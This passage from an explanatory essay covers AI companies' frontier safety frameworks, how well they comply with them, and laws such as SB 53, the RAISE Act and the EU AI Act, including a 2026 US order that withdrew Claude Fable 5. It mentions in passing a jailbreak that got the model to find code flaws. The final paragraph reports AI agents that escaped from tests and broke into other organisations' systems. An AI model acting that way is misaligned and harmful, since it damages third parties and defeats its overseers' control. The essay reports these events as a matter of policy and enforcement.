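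Losing the old promise seems to matter more for correcting the incentive than Williams and Freund suggest. Under that promise, releasing a model that should have been paused would have been a scandal, even if nobody ever misused it. Missing a non-binding goal is much less embarrassing. However, Anthropic kept its firm promise on ASL-3 protections, so the change mostly affects safeguards it has yet to build.

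Later versions restored a little of what Anthropic had removed, but versions 3.1 to 3.3 did not bring back the promise to pause. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.1, from April, states explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

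Version 3.0 also removed the policy's references to hacking, which had never been one of its formal categories. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. This was one of the company's most conspicuous acts of restraint, and its framework had no threshold for the danger involved. The decision is reassuring about Anthropic's willingness to act, but it suggests that frameworks deserve less credit for such caution than it may seem.

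### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, hacking and AI research, and in September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed the closely related subject of persuasion from its own framework. The two companies have similar products but disagreed about whether to class AI persuasion as a severe risk, which suggests that the boundary depends partly on judgement.

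Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The threshold was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model would not cross it if people could already cause the same catastrophe with another company's model. Meta therefore took rivals into account from the start, whereas OpenAI does so only if a rival lowers the standard.

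xAI's framework of August 2025 measured what a model does after safeguards rather than what it is capable of. It set a limit of fewer than one answer in 20 to restricted requests about weapons. This is at least a number that outsiders can check, but it is not very strict. At a rate of one in 20, somebody who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A single answer would probably not be enough to build a weapon, though, and a real attacker's attempts would not be independent.

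AI companies increasingly doubt that voluntary promises will be enough. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for collective action among AI companies and government measures "that shift incentives". Both companies would benefit from rules that also bind their competitors, but one would also expect them to want such rules if competition really does put a company at a disadvantage for being careful alone.

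### How well companies comply

Ratings of the frameworks are mostly poor. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and gave scores from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. But the study graded only what companies had written, and a company with a vague framework may still have good safeguards.

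*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept promises made to the American government from 2023 onwards, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. Some companies may have had better security than they disclosed, since publishing the details could help thieves.

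The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 gave companies low marks for "existential safety". This suggests that frameworks focused on catastrophe have not made companies look well prepared for one, though the companies might have scored even lower without them.

After the first year of its policy, Anthropic publicly reported that it had completed one set of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The second lapse matters more, because a test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability will not trigger the safeguard. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case. It has since promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its main procedures.

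A company can also comply by changing the requirement. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The old wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called the revision minor, and sophisticated insiders are very hard to stop. But a study that checked only whether the company met its current standard would miss the change.

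### Who deals with everyday abuse

The frameworks leave most everyday abuse to other teams and rules. Anthropic's policy covers only the most severe harms, and refers readers to its usage policy and its research on social effects for other concerns. OpenAI's November account of its post-release investigations mentions people who misuse models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, people who copy its models, and misconduct by the models themselves. OpenAI covers scammers and propagandists in its threat reports instead.

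This division keeps constant smaller cases from displacing work on catastrophic misuse, as Holmström and Milgrom's analysis would suggest. At companies that take their frameworks seriously, it helps explain why safeguards against biological weapons can be stronger than those against more common abuse. Competition can still weaken the safeguards, especially when they become expensive, and frameworks don't restrain companies that haven't adopted them.

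The same division leaves the handling of everyday abuse to ordinary commercial incentives. No comparable promise requires a company to check for consent when its software can clone a stranger's voice from a short recording. Likewise, xAI's limit on answers about weapons did not cover Grok's altering of people's photographs.

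## Laws that require safeguards

A company can legally abandon a voluntary promise, but since 1 January 2026 California has been able to fine a large AI company that fails to follow its own published safety framework. New York will have a similar power from 2027, and the European Union can impose much larger fines on companies that neglect severe risks. For some kinds of misuse, regulators can now fine a company for a missing safeguard before anyone has been hurt.

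### Rules on catastrophic misuse

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and New York uses the same threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. OpenAI's framework had largely left out these risks.

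SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" safety frameworks, as the law firm Davis Polk puts it, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature first set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million (see Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The act does not let victims sue. It gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules, according to Davis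 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Both state laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

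The EU's AI Act is broader. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A code of practice from July 2025 details these duties and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing is a straightforward way to show that they comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

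### How large a fine has to be

In the earlier invented example, a safeguard against catastrophe was worth $400 million a year to the AI company, so the company refused to pay $1 billion for it.

Suppose the company has revenue of $50 billion a year, so the largest EU fine is $1.5 billion. Let q be the chance that regulators notice the missing safeguard in a given year and impose the maximum. The safeguard is now worth $400 million + q × $1.5 billion to the company, which will pay the $1 billion if q is above 40%. A single $1 million fine in California would make almost no difference, and the state would have to impose 600 of them a year to have the same effect.

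A $1.5 billion fine is only 0.03% of the $5 trillion of damage in the example, but it doesn't need to match the damage. Regulators can impose it for a missing safeguard even if no attack happens, so nobody has to trace an attack to the company's model. The company can also afford the fine, which avoids the judgment-proof problem. After a catastrophe, the same fine would be almost pointless, because lawsuits would already have bankrupted the company.

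Companies may adopt safeguards as cheap as Anthropic's newer biological classifiers out of self-interest, with little need for fines. Fines matter more for expensive precautions, such as delaying a profitable model. But such precautions are also the hardest to enforce, because regulators have to be confident that the cheaper alternative wasn't good enough.

### Publishing a framework and being safe

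Critics of laws like SB 53 can fairly object that a published framework doesn't make a model safe. A company can comply by choosing lenient thresholds, as it can under the Seoul commitments. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 leaves companies much more discretion to decide which risks are acceptable.

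SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and explains the reasons. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that SB 53 caused the decision. But when a state can fine companies for breaking promises, their lawyers have a reason to recommend promising less.

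The reply is that a penalty makes even a weak promise better than a strong one that can't be enforced. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked only bad publicity, and only if outsiders found out. Now the law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can fine a company for false statements about its safety. Large developers can also no longer go without a framework, as several companies did after promising one in Seoul.

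The penalty may also matter more than its size suggests, because business customers might avoid a supplier that had broken a safety law, and victims of an attack could use the violation as evidence of negligence. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for companies that would otherwise make a clear promise and quietly break it, but much less so for companies whose promises were weak from the start.

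### The order that withdrew Fable 5

The most expensive government action against an AI model in 2026 was a US Commerce Department order that did not come from any of these laws. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

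The government didn't explain its security concern in its letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak that involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the order followed concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

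The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Customers regained access the next day.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a licensing system in all but name. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, points out that the administration still hadn't published the "voluntary framework" for frontier models that it set up under a June executive order. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered. Conner sets out the case for calling this a licensing system in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*:

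- On 2 June, the executive order explicitly ruled out any mandatory licensing of new models.
- On 12 June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models anyway.
- On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.
- On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

Conner thinks these steps together create a licence, though none does so alone, because every company has seen what can happen to one that the government distrusts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the political right. No statute requires OpenAI to seek approval, and it might have agreed to the limited release without any threat. But it had just watched Anthropic lose two products, so it would have been unwise to treat such a request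 as optional.

An order like this can cost far more than a fine. If the withdrawn models earned a quarter of the hypothetical company's $50 billion in revenue, losing them for 19 days would cost about $650 million. But the threat of an order encourages better safeguards only if they make an order less likely. Anthropic says Fable 5's defences were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model, and the government withdrew it anyway. If companies can't tell what standard they must meet, they may put more effort into pleasing officials than into stopping misuse.

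Conner and Anthropic both accept that the government sometimes needs to block a dangerous model. Both want Congress to define that power, and Conner would add judicial review and mandatory disclosure.

### Laws on everyday abuse

Laws on sexual deepfakes differ in whether they apply to the person who publishes an image, the website that hosts it, or the AI that makes it.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't. The act doesn't require AI companies to stop their models from making these images.

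Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, requires social networks and search engines to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and reduce that risk. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Parliament wrote the act mainly for social networks, so it applies more clearly to pictures that Grok posts on X than to pictures that a chatbot makes privately for one user.

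The EU ban on "nudification" apps, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, prohibits selling or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. Providers need adequate technical safeguards, which can include ways of detecting abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For the invented company, the maximum would be $3.5 billion, more than twice the maximum for neglecting the risk of a biological attack.

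Scams get much less attention in these laws. None requires a chatbot to refuse to write phishing emails, or a voice-cloning company to check that the speaker has consented. The closest requirement is an EU rule that AI-generated output must carry a machine-readable mark. The grace period for older systems also ended on 2 December, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A mark could help a phone company recognise a cloned voice, but only if the company looks for it and the scammer hasn't removed it.

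### Which laws followed a scandal

| Law | Main concern | Maximum fine for a company | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risks | $1 million per violation | No AI catastrophe |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Catastrophic risks | $1 million, then $3 million | No AI catastrophe |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Mostly catastrophic risks | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No AI catastrophe, but the success of ChatGPT |
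| Take It Down Act (US) | Intimate images | Over $50,000 per violation | Deepfakes of schoolgirls and celebrities |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Illegal and harmful content online | 10% of revenue or £18 million | Years of concern about harm on social media |
| EU nudification ban | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | 7% of turnover or €35 million | Grok's images of real people |

Legislators evidently sometimes act before anyone is harmed. All three laws on catastrophic risks came before any known catastrophe, and the export-control order followed a demonstration rather than an attack. But the laws that followed public outrage generally carry heavier fines. The nudification ban also requires safeguards against a specific abuse, while the two state laws mostly let companies choose their own safeguards.

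Outrage may not be the only reason for this difference. Nobody has a legitimate reason to undress a stranger with AI, so a ban is easy to write. But virologists have good reasons to ask about viruses, and experts still disagree about which safeguards are adequate. The 7% maximum also predates the EU's response to Grok. It already applied to every practice that the AI Act prohibits, and the EU added nudification to that list.

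### Enforcement so far

A law changes a company's incentives only if the company expects enforcement. A day after the nudification ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but not all small operators withdrew before it took effect.

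The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes how, on the first day, the Commission also pressed the larger companies that lead users to these tools. It used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. People can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on regulators. In Britain, Ofcom's investigation of X has shown that even a law with large fines can work slowly.

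The EU has not yet fined anyone under its rules for general-purpose models. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed to January. As of 6 December, it was confirmed only that the Commission had asked both companies for information and was assessing their answers.

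The investigations would concern AI agents that escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, not customers who misused a model. They would therefore test whether the EU can punish a company for controlling its own AI poorly, and might establish little about the company's safeguards against scammers or terrorists. They could also fail because the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers had already disagreed in October about whether the act reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the Commission could have trouble punishing a company for dangerous tests until the company releases the model.
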